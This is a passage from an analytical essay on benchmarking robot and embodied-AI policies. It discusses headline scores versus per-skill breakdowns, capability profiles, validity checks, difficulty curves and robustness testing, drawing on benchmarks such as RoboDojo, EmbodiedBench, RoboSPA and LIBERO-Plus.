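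Wang and colleagues' next decision gives less support to advocates of breakdowns. They reported that the two motion settings had different strengths, but kept the fixed cap because it was simpler and the extra freedom "buys nothing overall". Deciding by the total was reasonable because the group scores were so noisy. Using the better setting for each group would have given a total of 41.7 on paper, but part of that gain would be luck, because picking the higher of two noisy scores favours whichever setting had the luckier run.

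The evidence about buyers and regulators is thinner. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) lists procurement guidelines and public policy among the places where evaluations play a part. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from a group of government evaluators, describes good reporting as a prerequisite for informed decisions. Neither shows that a breakdown of results has ever changed a buyer's choice, though there are good reasons why it should. Burnell and colleagues cite a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but misclassified darker-skinned women 34.5% of the time and lighter-skinned men 0.8% of the time. A buyer who saw only the 90% could not have known about this difference.

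A buyer has to pick one system, as does a researcher choosing a model to build on. Choosing between a robot that is better at precise work and one that is better at remembering implicitly weights one skill against the other, and a headline score uses the benchmark designer's weights. A buyer with the group scores can apply different weights, but nobody can recover the group scores from the total. Still, many buyers have no settled view of how much precision matters compared with memory. For them, an equal-weight average is a sensible default, and a table of 40 policies and five columns mostly adds work.

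Researchers also want one number because a shared target coordinates a field. The usual example is ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million labelled photographs that has no equivalent in robotics. For years, developers of image-recognition systems compared their systems by accuracy on a subset of 1,000 categories, and *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes the data set as key to driving early progress in deep learning.

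However, ImageNet worked partly because its average covered fairly similar things, since classifying a photograph is one well-defined skill, while an average over pouring, remembering and sorting mixes very different skills. A field could also coordinate on a shared set of tasks and publish every score, but this only partly answers the objection, because people can compete on one number far more easily than on five.

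Companies and authors also use breakdowns to advertise the column in which they look best. On RoboDojo's leaderboard of July 2026, each of the top four policies led at least one task group. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA was first overall and on Long-horizon and Memory tasks, Spatial Forcing on Generalization, X-VLA on Precision and π0.5 on Open. π0.5 led the Open group with a score of 1.98 out of 100, 0.2 points ahead of Spatial Forcing, and every policy succeeded in fewer than 2% of the episodes there.

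Headline scores don't prevent this sort of selection. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* warns that authors can already choose the subset of benchmarks on which their model does best. A leaderboard can't control what a company puts in its announcement, but it can at least show every column for every entrant, in an order the entrants don't control, so that anyone who checks a claim also sees the entrant's other results.

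### A total beside its parts

None of the four claims requires dropping the headline score. Burnell and colleagues ask for breakdowns "instead of, or alongside" aggregate figures, and for evaluators to explain how they combined the results. RoboDojo already does much of this, since its weighting rule is public and its leaderboard shows the total next to the five group scores.

Burnell and colleagues go further and want evaluators to release the result of every test item, so that others can break the results down in ways the original team didn't think of. This takes few resources compared with running the tests, but it is rare. They cite an analysis that found that only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences reported their evaluation results in full.

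Readers who have the weights and the group scores can compute their own totals. For the two motion settings, a laboratory that mostly inserts tubes into racks might give Precision half the weight and split the rest equally among the other four groups. The fixed cap then scores higher, 33.1 to 29.1. A team building a robot that must remember where people left things might give half the weight to Memory instead, and then the model-chosen lengths score higher, 46.3 to 42.3. Either lead could vanish in a second run, because it depends on a group score from about 20 episodes. A breakdown that readers will reweight needs an episode count and a margin of error next to every column.

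## Capability profiles: scores by skill

A capability profile is a set of scores, one for each skill or kind of task. RoboDojo's five group scores form a profile, while its 42 task scores are only a list. GPT-6 Astra's score of 6.0 on the insert_tubes task measures only how well it slides tubes into one rack. Its Precision score of 12.7 is an average over eight tasks, but the label leads readers to expect that Astra will also struggle with accurate movements that RoboDojo doesn't test. A profile is useful only if such expectations are usually right.

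Scoring agents by skill predates language models that control robots. In 2019, DeepMind researchers released bsuite, a set of small experiments for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. They tagged each experiment with the abilities it targeted, such as memory or exploration, and plotted an agent's score for each tag on a radar chart.

### Sorting whole tasks into groups

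Most embodied benchmarks that report a capability profile build it by sorting complete tasks into groups. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 1,128 tasks from four simulated environments into six subsets. In EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat, the agent does household chores by choosing ready-made skills from a menu, such as "find an apple". The other two environments require small movements, to steer through a room in EB-Navigation and to move a robot arm in EB-Manipulation. EB-Navigation has no tasks in the Spatial Awareness subset, and EB-Manipulation has none in the Long Horizon subset.

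| Subset | What sets its tasks apart |
|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary tasks of low to medium difficulty |
| Common Sense | The instruction describes an object indirectly, such as a fridge as something that keeps food fresh |
| Complex Instruction | The request sits inside a longer text, some of it irrelevant |
| Spatial Awareness | The instruction identifies an object by its position relative to others |
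| Visual Appearance | The instruction identifies an object by its colour or shape |
| Long Horizon | The task needs many actions, usually more than 15 in EB-ALFRED |

Four of these subsets differ from Base mainly in how the instruction describes the task, so a drop from the Base score is fairly easy to interpret. In EB-Habitat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 96% of the Base tasks but only 38% of the Spatial Awareness tasks. RoboDojo's groups contain different tasks, so a similar gap between two of them could mean that the agent lacks a skill or that one group's tasks are harder.

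Every task also needs skills from outside its group. RoboDojo's make_kong, a mahjong task, is in the Long-horizon group. Astra scored 0 on it over 50 episodes, while the best VLA succeeded 90% of the time. Yet Zhang and colleagues describe an episode in which Astra chose the right tile, the one that matched the opponent's play. Astra's zero lowers its Long-horizon score even if it failed at handling the tile.

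### Testing skills one at a time

The alternative is to design a separate test for each skill and remove the other difficulties from it. Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, built a benchmark called NativeEmbodied on this principle. It has 1,085 samples in simulated rooms and tests four skills:

- **Perception:** The agent lists the objects in view, where each one is and what it is resting on or in.
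- **Alignment:** The agent starts close to an object and turns its view until a crosshair is on it. It can't walk.
- **Navigation:** The agent starts in the far corner of a room with the target in sight and must get within a metre of it.
- **Planning:** The agent does a household task using commands that take it straight to places, so it doesn't have to steer.

The same benchmark has three complex tasks that combine these skills. In Exploration, the agent looks around a room to answer a question about it. In Search, it finds an object, approaches it and puts the crosshair on it. In Interaction, it moves an object to a given place. The results for three of the 15 models show how uneven the skills can be (perception is an F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly listed objects, and the rest are success rates in per cent):

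| Model | Perception | Alignment | Navigation | Planning | Search | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84.0 | 64.2 | 63.2 | 72.5 | 34.6 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79.6 | 39.3 | 53.5 | 67.9 | 4.6 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4o | 74.3 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 58.6 | 0.7 | 22.3 |

GPT-4o could describe a room reasonably well but could hardly ever centre its view on an object in plain sight, a difference that a 0.7% success rate on Search would not have shown.

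*BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, divides embodied tasks more finely, testing 14 skills with 4,469 questions about images and videos. To rinse a cup, for example, a model might have to identify the next step, where the tap is relative to the stove, which pixels show the tap's handle and which motion would turn it on. GPT-5 scored highest of the 20 models tested, at 52%, while five human volunteers averaged 89% on a subset of the questions.

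Question-and-answer tests are cheap to run and isolate skills well, but the model never moves anything. A model that can point to a tap in a photograph may still fail to turn it on. BEAR includes 35 household episodes broken into steps, but each step is still a question, and a model passes an episode only if it answers every one correctly.

Qi et al. concluded that perception was a major bottleneck after attributing 54.8% of GPT-4o's errors to it and 22.4% to reasoning. Peng et al. concluded that perception was already mature, because giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet an accurate text description of everything in view did not significantly improve its results on the complex tasks. The teams tested different models and also defined perception differently, so a developer who read only the column headings would get contradictory advice. In NativeEmbodied, perception means naming objects and saying roughly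 where they are, while Qi et al. also include pinpointing a handle or recognising a stirring motion.

### A leader with an uneven profile

GPT-6 Astra took first place on RoboDojo in September 2026 with an average score of 29.0, against 24.9 for DM0.5, the best of the 40 public policies. The group scores that Zhang and colleagues reported differ far more than these averages. The last column ranks Astra against the 40 policies in each group.

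| Group | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Astra's rank of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 33.4 | 15.8 | 1 |
| Precision | 12.7 | 24.8 | 13 |
| Long-horizon | 21.5 | 33.7 | 10 |
| Memory | 43.0 | 47.7 | 2 |
| Open | 34.4 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Average | 29.0 | 24.9 | 1 |

Astra's first place depends on the Open group, for which the trained policies had no demonstrations and Astra had a written description of each task. DM0.5 leads by 30.5 to 27.6 on average over the other four groups. Astra pushed a T-shaped block into position in 60% of episodes, while no public policy reached 1%. It never succeeded at inserting tubes, which DM0.5 did in 59% of episodes. Other teams later got higher totals from Astra by changing the harness.

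A profile also covers only the skills its designers thought to include. RoboDojo has no safety score, yet Zhang and colleagues halted their trials on physical robots because of unsafe movements. From the trials they kept, they judged that Astra interpreted its tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely. A laboratory could not have foreseen the equipment damage from any of RoboDojo's five scores.

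### The same model in other bodies

RoboDojo tests two arms at a table. The robotics company Galbot tried Astra on a much wider range of work in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), which covers six domains:

| Domain | Result |
|---|---|
| Arms with grippers | 49 of 50 trials on ten RoboLab tasks, against 18 for the VLA π0.5 |
| Hands with fingers | Score of 16.6 out of 100 on ten tasks, against 44.2 for π0.5 |
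| Arm on a moving base | 38.7% of household episodes, with help from a trained policy |
| Navigation | 92% at following route instructions and 82% at finding objects |
| Walking | None of five attempts at an obstacle course reached the goal |
| Humanoid tasks | Better than the baseline methods on 13 of 30, with pretrained controllers moving the body |

These scores aren't directly comparable because some are success rates, others give partial credit, and the navigation tests may be easier than the hand tests. Comparing Astra with π0.5 on the same cases is more informative, but π0.5's training differed between the two comparisons. The Galbot Team had trained it on 100 demonstrations of each finger task, whereas it had no training on the RoboLab test tasks.

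The study also tested a hybrid in which π0.5 proposed movements and Astra accepted or corrected them. On the finger tasks the hybrid scored 61.6, well above either system alone, even though Astra intervened in only 12% of the steps. On RoboLab the hybrid succeeded in 46 of 50 trials, which was worse than Astra alone. So anyone describing Astra as weak at handling objects with fingers needs to specify what else was in the system.

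Scores also depend on the harness, even for the same model on the same task. One of RoboDojo's Memory tasks is to repeat a sorting sequence that the robot has just seen. Astra averaged 58.9 on it in Zhang and colleagues' harness and 0 in the Galbot Team's direct-control harness, though the 0 comes from only five trials.

### Taking away what the skill needs

Whether a sub-score measures the skill it names is a question of validity. One check is to remove an input that the skill can't do without. If the score stays the same, it was measuring something else. Yang and colleagues ran this check on EmbodiedBench by giving GPT-4o the same tasks without images:

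| Environment | All tasks, with images | All tasks, without | Visual Appearance, with images | Visual Appearance, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 56.3 | 58.0 | 46 | 52 |
| EB-Habitat | 59.0 | 56.0 | 68 | 74 |
| EB-Navigation | 57.7 | 17.4 | 60.0 | 16.7 |
| EB-Manipulation | 28.9 | 16.2 | 19.4 | 19.4 |

In both household environments, GPT-4o did slightly better on the Visual Appearance subset without images. This is good evidence that the subset didn't measure the use of vision, at least in this model. Each gap is only three episodes out of 50, too small to be evidence that images hurt. In EB-Manipulation, images helped overall but made no difference on the Visual Appearance tasks. The subset depended on images only in EB-Navigation.

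The text the agent receives probably explains this. The EB-ALFRED menu lists 171 to 298 actions, most of which name an object, and "find" takes the agent to the named object. A model that reads a description of a round, flat thing for frying can pick "find a Pan" without using the images. The environment also returns an explanation when an action fails. When Yang and colleagues removed those explanations, GPT-4o's success on the Base subset of EB-ALFRED fell by 10 percentage points, a larger change than removing the images caused.

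The images did matter for one household subset, Long Horizon in EB-Habitat, where GPT-4o fell from 64% to 36% without them. This subset depended on vision more than any other household subset, including the one named for vision. In EB-Habitat the agent can travel only to furniture and has to look for objects there, so perhaps long tasks gave it more chances to avoid a search by seeing where an object was.

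Yang and colleagues' comparison covers models from early 2025 and before. Tupini, Liden and colleagues (2026) designed *AsgardBench* partly in response. They criticise EmbodiedBench and similar suites because detailed failure messages can substitute for visual perception. Their 108 tasks use the same kind of simulated kitchen but leave out those messages. For example, the agent is told to drink the coffee in a mug, then wash the mug and put it away. The mug may be clean or dirty, full or empty, and the sink may already be full of other things. At each turn the agent writes a complete plan, but the software carries out only the first step. The agent then gets new images and learns whether the step succeeded, but not why.

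On AsgardBench, all but the weakest models more than doubled their success rates when given images, according to Microsoft's blog post about the benchmark. Detailed failure messages raised every model's score, but the strongest models with images still beat text-only agents that had those messages.

AsgardBench therefore passes the check that EmbodiedBench's household tasks failed. This shows that the tasks require images, but not that the score measures the ability to revise a plan, as Tupini and colleagues intend. An agent that can't tell a dirty mug from a clean one will fail however well it plans. Microsoft reports that models both misread small visual details and lost track of which steps they had finished.

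### Whether sub-scores tell agents apart

If every subset ranks the agents in the same order, the profile adds little to the total score. EmbodiedBench comes close to this. Across the 19 models that Yang and colleagues tested with images on EB-ALFRED, Base scores correlate at 0.97 with Visual Appearance scores. The lowest correlation between Base and any other subset is 0.92, for Long Horizon.

Some of that agreement comes from the range of models, because the weakest failed at nearly everything and the strongest did fairly well at everything. The leading models could still have different strengths. Yang and colleagues point out that GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on EB-Habitat's Long Horizon tasks, 64% to 58%, although Claude was better overall, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro beat GPT-4o by 10 points on Spatial Awareness in EB-Manipulation. These leads are three episodes out of 50 and five out of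 48. A success rate near 50% on 50 episodes is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so neither result establishes that the models have different strengths.

RoboDojo's groups separate systems much more clearly. The VLA G0.5 outscored DM0.5 on Long-horizon tasks, 44.1 to 33.7, but scored only 8.6 on Memory, where DM0.5 scored 47.7. Each score is based on at least 300 episodes.

A group of tasks can distinguish between agents even if the tasks don't all measure the same skill. If RoboDojo's six Memory tasks all tested the same skill, an agent that did well on some would tend to do well on the rest.

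| Memory task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| cover_blocks | 49.3 | 100.0 |
| press_by_number | 70.0 | 95.3 |
| match_and_pick_from_conveyor | 62.0 | 70.7 |
| swap_blocks | 0.0 | 18.7 |
| imitate_sorting_sequence | 58.9 | 1.8 |
| swap_T | 18.0 | 0.0 |

DM0.5 is excellent at three of these tasks and poor at the other three, so few of its scores are close to its average of 47.7. This may be because it learned particular routines from the demonstrations, or because the tasks need different kinds of memory. Someone who wants a robot to remember where people left things would learn more from the six rows than from the label.

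A task's skill label also depends on who assigns it. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, tested Astra on 164 tasks from five benchmarks, including all 42 from RoboDojo, and let a task count towards several skills. They classed 21 of the RoboDojo tasks as needing precision, while RoboDojo's own Precision group has eight.

Pooling tasks across benchmarks also distorted the comparison between skills. Zhou and colleagues report a success rate of 73% for task understanding and 57% for memory, but the episodes for the two skills came from different mixes of benchmarks. Most of the task-understanding episodes came from LIBERO-Plus, where Astra succeeded 87% of the time, while all the memory episodes came from the much harder RoboDojo. Within RoboDojo, the only one of the five benchmarks with tasks of both kinds, Astra did better on memory (57%)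 than on task understanding (31%). Zhou and colleagues caution that the comparisons reflect the difficulty of the tasks as well as the model's abilities.

### Whether sub-scores predict other tasks

The strictest check is prediction, since the reason for naming a skill is to say something about tasks outside the test. NativeEmbodied allows a rough version of this because the same 15 models took both the skill tests and the complex tasks. The correlations, calculated from Peng and colleagues' results, are:

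| Skill score | Correlation with Search | Correlation with Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Alignment | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Navigation | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Planning | 0.53 | 0.93 |

Alignment is the best predictor of search and planning the best predictor of interaction, which makes sense because a search ends with a crosshair on an object, while interaction is a chain of steps. However, the planning test is itself a household task with the steering removed, so its results were bound to resemble those for interaction.

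Correlations can mislead, however, because a better model tends to be better at everything. Perception has a correlation of 0.81 with Interaction, yet giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet perfect perception made no significant difference. Peng and colleagues found this by supplying one skill at a time: a text description of the scene for perception, a command that aimed the model's view for alignment, a jump to any visible object for navigation, and a ready-made list of subtasks for planning. Help with navigation improved Search, Exploration and Interaction, despite navigation's weak correlations. Help with alignment improved Search even more, and help with planning improved Exploration and Interaction.

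This kind of experiment is better evidence than a table of correlations, though Peng and colleagues ran it on a single model. Qi and colleagues offer related support for their diagnosis of weak perception. They gave GPT-5 tools that located objects and drew their paths. Its BEAR score rose by about 9 points, and the tools also improved results on simulated manipulation tasks.

### What the analysis needs

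To test whether a sub-score helps predict performance, researchers would hold out some tasks, predict each agent's results on them from its total score, and then predict them again with the relevant sub-score added. If the second set of predictions is no better, the sub-score adds nothing to the prediction. Most benchmarks can't support this test because it requires every agent's result on every task, and their designers publish only averages.

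Stanford AIMS Lab's *EmbodiedBench* page records whether each of 11 models succeeded or failed on 969 tasks. It has about 9,900 results, which cover 93% of the model-task combinations. The page is part of the lab's *Measurement Data Bank*, which covers 270 benchmarks.

The page also shows parts of the models' written answers, which can show why they failed a task. One task is to stack a maroon cylinder and a navy one. Six of the models' answers list the same four positions but differ on which colour is at each. Qwen2.5-VL-72B succeeded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 90B and Qwen-VL-Max listed the same positions for the two cylinders as Qwen2.5-VL-72B but still failed, so misreading the colours can't have caused their failures. Gemini 2.0 Flash and InternVL2.5-78B listed a different position for at least one of the two. All five failures would count the same in a single score for visual skill.

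Item-level data can also expose doubtful tasks. No model completed a task that involves moving a strawberry from one kitchen counter to another, in which the instruction identifies the destination only as the "right receptacle" of the left counter. The task could be a demanding test of spatial awareness, or the instruction could be hard for anyone to interpret. A person would have to check the scene to find out.

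A standard tool for analysing such data is item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. In its simplest form, the chance of success depends only on the gap between the agent's ability and the task's difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A version with several abilities per agent would test the profile directly by showing whether one ability is enough to explain the results. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examines a difficulty with this plan. The method comes from exams that many people sit, whereas AI benchmarks tend to have few models and a great many tasks. If two subsets had a correlation of 0.9 across EmbodiedBench's 11 models, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.65 to 0.97, so the subsets could measure nearly the same thing or differ a good deal. Hundreds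 more tasks would make each model's scores more precise but would not narrow that range much, because it depends mainly on the number of models.

Testing more models wouldn't settle what to call the abilities that the analysis found. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, a chapter on measuring AI, argues that no purely statistical procedure can show that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Someone who knows the tasks still has to decide whether to call a cluster of them "memory", then test that label by experiment, for example by giving the agent a written note of what it saw and checking whether its score rises.

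## Trends: harder tasks and newer models

A capability profile describes an agent at one level of difficulty and one point in time. Researchers also study how results change as tasks get harder and as newer models arrive, and call both "trends". A difficulty curve plots one agent's success against one controlled factor, such as the number of steps or the amount of clutter. A release trend plots successive models' results on the same tests. The release trend can rise without progress on harder tasks, for example when a new model does far better than the old one on tidy tables but fails just as often on cluttered ones.

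### Reading a difficulty curve

To plot success against clutter, an evaluator picks one task, such as putting a cup in a sink, and runs it with 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 irrelevant objects on the counter. The instruction, lighting, step limit and cup position stay the same at every level, which is easy in simulation because the evaluator can reuse the random seeds. If the success rate changes by more than chance would explain, clutter is the cause.

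Two invented agents have the same average and very different curves (success rates in per cent):

| Irrelevant objects | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Agent B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The slope is the number of points an agent loses from one level to the next. Agent B's slope is zero, so clutter isn't what makes it fail. Its developers should look for a fault that causes half of all episodes to fail however cluttered the counter is, such as a weak grip. Agent A does lose points as clutter increases. It is much better than B in a tidy kitchen but worse in a messy one.

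The tie also depends on which levels the evaluator chose. Without the 20-object level, A would lead by 60% to 50%.

A cliff is a collapse between two neighbouring levels, with little change on either side. Testing at a single level can miss a cliff, because an agent may look dependable until just before it. Five levels may be too few to tell a cliff from a steep slope. For example, A could lose its 30 points between 10 and 15 objects gradually, or all at once at the twelfth. Each level also needs enough episodes. With 20 per level, a success rate of 50% is uncertain by about 22 points either way, so an apparent cliff can be due to chance.

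When agents almost never succeed on a test (the floor) or almost always succeed (the ceiling), the test no longer detects differences between them or improvements in any one of them.

### Five levels of the same task

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSPA*, built 56 simulated tabletop tasks with five levels each. In 24 of them the robot must pick the right object out of several, and higher levels add objects. In the other 32 it must carry out a procedure, and higher levels add steps. They trained four VLAs separately on each task, with demonstrations from all five levels, and ran 100 episodes per level. Average success fell from 55.2% at level 1 to 22.3% at level 5 for π0.5, and from 50.4% to 19.9% for X-VLA. The two weaker models, GO-1 and RDT, were below 10% at level 5.

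The curves for single tasks have very different shapes:

| Task | Model | Level 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click a bell repeatedly | π0.5 | 93 | 84 | 87 | 95 | 90 | Near the ceiling |
| Put bottles in a dustbin | π0.5 | 95 | 85 | 81 | 74 | 61 | Slope |
| Stamp seals, press a stapler | π0.5 | 77 | 82 | 8 | 7 | 1 | Cliff |
| Restore remembered orientations | π0.5 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Floor |
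| Lift a pot repeatedly | X-VLA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Floor throughout |

X-VLA also drops sharply on the stamping task between levels 2 and 3, from 86% to 4%. When two different models fail at the same level, the cause is more likely something about the task at that level, so a developer should start by watching videos of level 3. The pot task is feasible, since RDT, the weakest model overall, lifted the pot in 56% to 76% of episodes. But X-VLA already fails at level 1, so its curve doesn't show whether it can count repetitions.

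How quickly success drops as tasks get harder also depends on the robot. Fan and colleagues trained and tested X-VLA on five kinds of arm, using one task from each of their ten categories, and level 5 was harder than level 1 in every case. But on the bottle task, the Piper arm did better than the ARX-X5 at level 1 (96% against 64%) and worse at levels 3 (9% against 59%) and 5 (0% against 27%), so testing only the easiest level would have favored the Piper.

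Longer procedures should lower success even for an agent that plans perfectly. If it completes each step 90% of the time and the steps are independent, it finishes five steps 59% of the time and ten steps 35% of the time. A drop in success on longer procedures is therefore weak evidence that an agent loses track of its plan. Fan and colleagues also report the share of subtasks completed, which gives a little more information when success rates are near zero. All four models scored 0.0% on the memory tasks at level 5 but completed between 3.6% and 11.4% of the subtasks.

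The object-picking tasks have a subtler problem. A robot that grabs at random is right half the time with two objects and one time in six with six, so success falls as objects are added even if the robot understands none of the instructions. Fan and colleagues correct for this with

corrected score = 100 × (success rate − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

where n is the number of objects. Perfect selection scores 100 and random selection scores 0. π0.5's success at picking a block by size fell from 58% to 13%, but its corrected score only went from 16 to −4.4. Across all the picking tasks, X-VLA's raw success fell from 41.9% to 23.9% while its corrected score rose from 2.7 to 10.8. Fan and colleagues read the raw decline as a sign that spatial complexity weakens the models' ability to find the target. Their corrected scores don't support that. The models were barely better than guessing at any level, so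 they had little ability to lose.

The correction treats every failure as a wrong choice, even though some are failed grasps. A robot that guesses at random and drops 30% of what it picks up scores −30 with two objects and −6 with six, so its score rises although it is no better at choosing or grasping. This effect may explain part of X-VLA's rise.

Control tasks help separate grasping from choosing the right object. Fan and colleagues ran versions with the same number of objects but an easy cue, such as colour, and success changed little (for colour, from 80.6% at level 1 to 74.0% at level 5). Extra objects alone therefore don't make grasping much harder. A better correction would first divide the success rate on the harder task by the rate on the easy version.

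When the instruction describes positions from another viewpoint, π0.5's score fell only from 41.2% to 37.6% across the difficulty levels. The corrected scores imply that these tasks have three objects at level 1 and four at every later level, so they hardly got harder.

### One condition at a time

Other benchmarks keep the task the same and change the conditions around it. *LIBERO-Plus* takes tasks from LIBERO, a widely used simulated tabletop suite, and changes one of seven factors at a time. *DIVA* (2026), which presents a new VLA, describes the protocol. Developers train only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, and the agent attempts each of the 10,030 variants once. The results below cover OpenVLA-OFT, as reported in *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and a newer world action model, as reported in *ΔWAM* (2026).

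| Factor changed | Variants | OpenVLA-OFT | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1,599 | 56.4% | 60.9% |
| Robot's starting pose | 1,550 | 31.9% | 96.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 79.5% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Background | 1,076 | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 74.2% | 58.4% |
| Reported total | 10,030 | 69.6% | 87.8% |

ΔWAM's total is 18 points higher than the older model's, but it does worse when objects move. Even a perfect score on the last factor, sensor noise, would bring ΔWAM's total to only 83.4% with the official mix of variants, so the reported 87.8% probably comes from a different mix. OpenVLA-OFT also has two totals. Pooling its variants gives 69.6%, while *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) quotes 71.4%, the plain average of the seven factors. The system in that paper, w²VLA,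 came fourth of fourteen with a total near 69.5%. It had the best result under sensor noise, at 88.1%, but succeeded only 9.8% of the time when the camera moved.

Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-DexBench*, have simulated five-fingered hands do 30 tasks such as turning a dishwasher knob. Each policy attempts a task 20 times under normal conditions and 20 times under each of four variations:

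- **Camera:** The main camera swings up to 7.5° sideways and 5° up or down, with small changes of distance and field of view.
- **Lighting:** Ambient light varies between 70% and 130% of normal, and the colour shifts slightly.
- **Physical:** Properties such as mass, friction and joint damping change.
- **Spatial:** Objects, and sometimes the robot, start up to 1.5 times as far from their usual places as they did in the demonstrations.

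Testing every policy on the same seeds and layouts is good experimental design, but Cheng and colleagues pool all 100 episodes into one success rate per task. The best policy, π0.5, averaged 24.4%, and a developer can't tell from this whether lighting or friction caused the failures. Each variation has 600 episodes per policy across the 30 tasks, enough to measure its success rate to within about four percentage points, so a breakdown would have required no extra testing.

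Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, the paper behind RoboLab-120, do publish the separate effects. Rewording the instructions more vaguely, with the tasks and scenes unchanged, cut π0.5's success from 28.0% to 15.3%. They varied physical conditions on two easy tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl:

| Condition | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects moved up to 10 cm | 95% | 55% | 22.5% |
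| Objects moved up to 20 cm | 95% | 40% | 20% |
| Objects moved up to 30 cm | 62.5% | 35% | 17.5% |
| External camera moved | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% | 25% | 10% |

π0.5 has a cliff somewhere past 20 cm, while π0-FAST declines gently from a much lower start. All three depend more on the wrist camera than on the external one. Evo-DexBench's camera variation leaves the wrist cameras alone, so it may miss the more damaging kind of camera error. Yang and colleagues also describe the models as robust to lighting. That is true of π0.5, which stayed at 90% or above, but the older π0 succeeded 70% of the time in dim light and never with strong shadows or overexposure.

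They also turn the usual question around and ask which conditions the successful episodes had in common. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(condition | success) ∝ p(success | condition) × p(condition)

If the evaluator samples all conditions equally often, the last term is constant, and the result has the same shape as the difficulty curve. For the wrist camera, it peaks sharply at the normal position, and for objects, it peaks about half a metre from the robot. But the result does not preserve the curve's height. An agent whose success rate falls from 90% to 45% gives the same result as one whose rate falls from 10% to 5%, so the report also needs to include the plain success rates.

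### Levels that change several things at once

RoboLab's own difficulty levels work differently. Yang and colleagues compute

difficulty = number of subtasks + weight of the hardest skill

where the weight is 0 for recognising an object, 1 for spatial reasoning, 2 for procedural reasoning and 3 for turning objects over or handling moving ones. Scores up to 2 count as simple, 3 and 4 as moderate, and 5 or more as complex. A task with one subtask that involves turning a mug upright scores 4, and so does one that involves picking out four objects by colour. They have little in common except the number.

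π0.5 succeeded on 29.7% of episodes in simple tasks, 31.5% in moderate ones and 13.5% in complex ones. The first two levels don't differ in difficulty for this model, and the drop at the third could come from length or from skill. Sorting the tasks by length alone doesn't fully solve this. π0.5 scored 0% on tasks just shorter and just longer than seven subtasks and about 20% at seven. Yang and colleagues traced the spike to a single task that consists of putting cubes and blocks in a bin, over and over, and warn against reading the graph as a clean curve.

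RoboSPA has a similar oddity. On a task that involves placing an object on a scale, pressing and putting things back, π0.5's success went 19%, 36%, 56%, 6%, 5%. If each level only added steps to the one before, success could hardly triple by level 3, and with 100 episodes per level the rise isn't luck. (RDT's five figures for this task are identical to its figures for lifting a fan, which looks like a copying error.)

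A single named factor in a benchmark can combine two different changes. LIBERO-Plus's layout variants either add distracting objects or move the target, so ΔWAM's 58.4% on them could reflect trouble with clutter or with reaching. RoboLab measures camera displacement as the distance moved in metres plus the rotation in radians, so a 10 cm shift and a 5.7° tilt count as equal, though they may not affect a policy's performance equally.

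Testing every combination of factors separates their effects. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 30% when the table gets more cluttered and the task gets longer. If the agent scores 75% on short tasks with clutter and 35% on long tasks without it, task length accounts for nearly all of the drop. Testing all four combinations takes twice as many episodes, but it can also show interactions, such as clutter that lowers success only on long tasks.

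### The Robot Intelligence Index

Measuring a trend across model releases instead requires keeping the tests fixed while the models change. Playground's Robot Intelligence Index, dated 23 November 2026, is the most ambitious attempt to do this for robots. It combines results from several benchmarks into one rating per policy. As with Elo ratings, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds, in this case of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark, and each doubling of the odds adds about 120 points. π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024, has a rating of about 1250. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, has a rating of 2051, which puts its odds of outscoring π0 at about 100 to 1.

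According to Playground's fitted trends, the leader's odds doubled about every five months over two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. The leader's rating gain rose from about 24 points a month to about 24 a week. Playground sells evaluations to robot developers, so it benefits when they believe the field is moving too fast to skip testing.

Results broken down by skill are more useful than the overall rating curve. On precision tasks, Playground found no measurable progress between August 2025 and August 2026, and then the leader's odds rose 21-fold in three months. The overall rating improved slowly but steadily during that year, which hid the lack of progress on precision tasks. Scores can also stay flat because of a floor effect, in which models improve at parts of a task that is too hard for any of them to finish.

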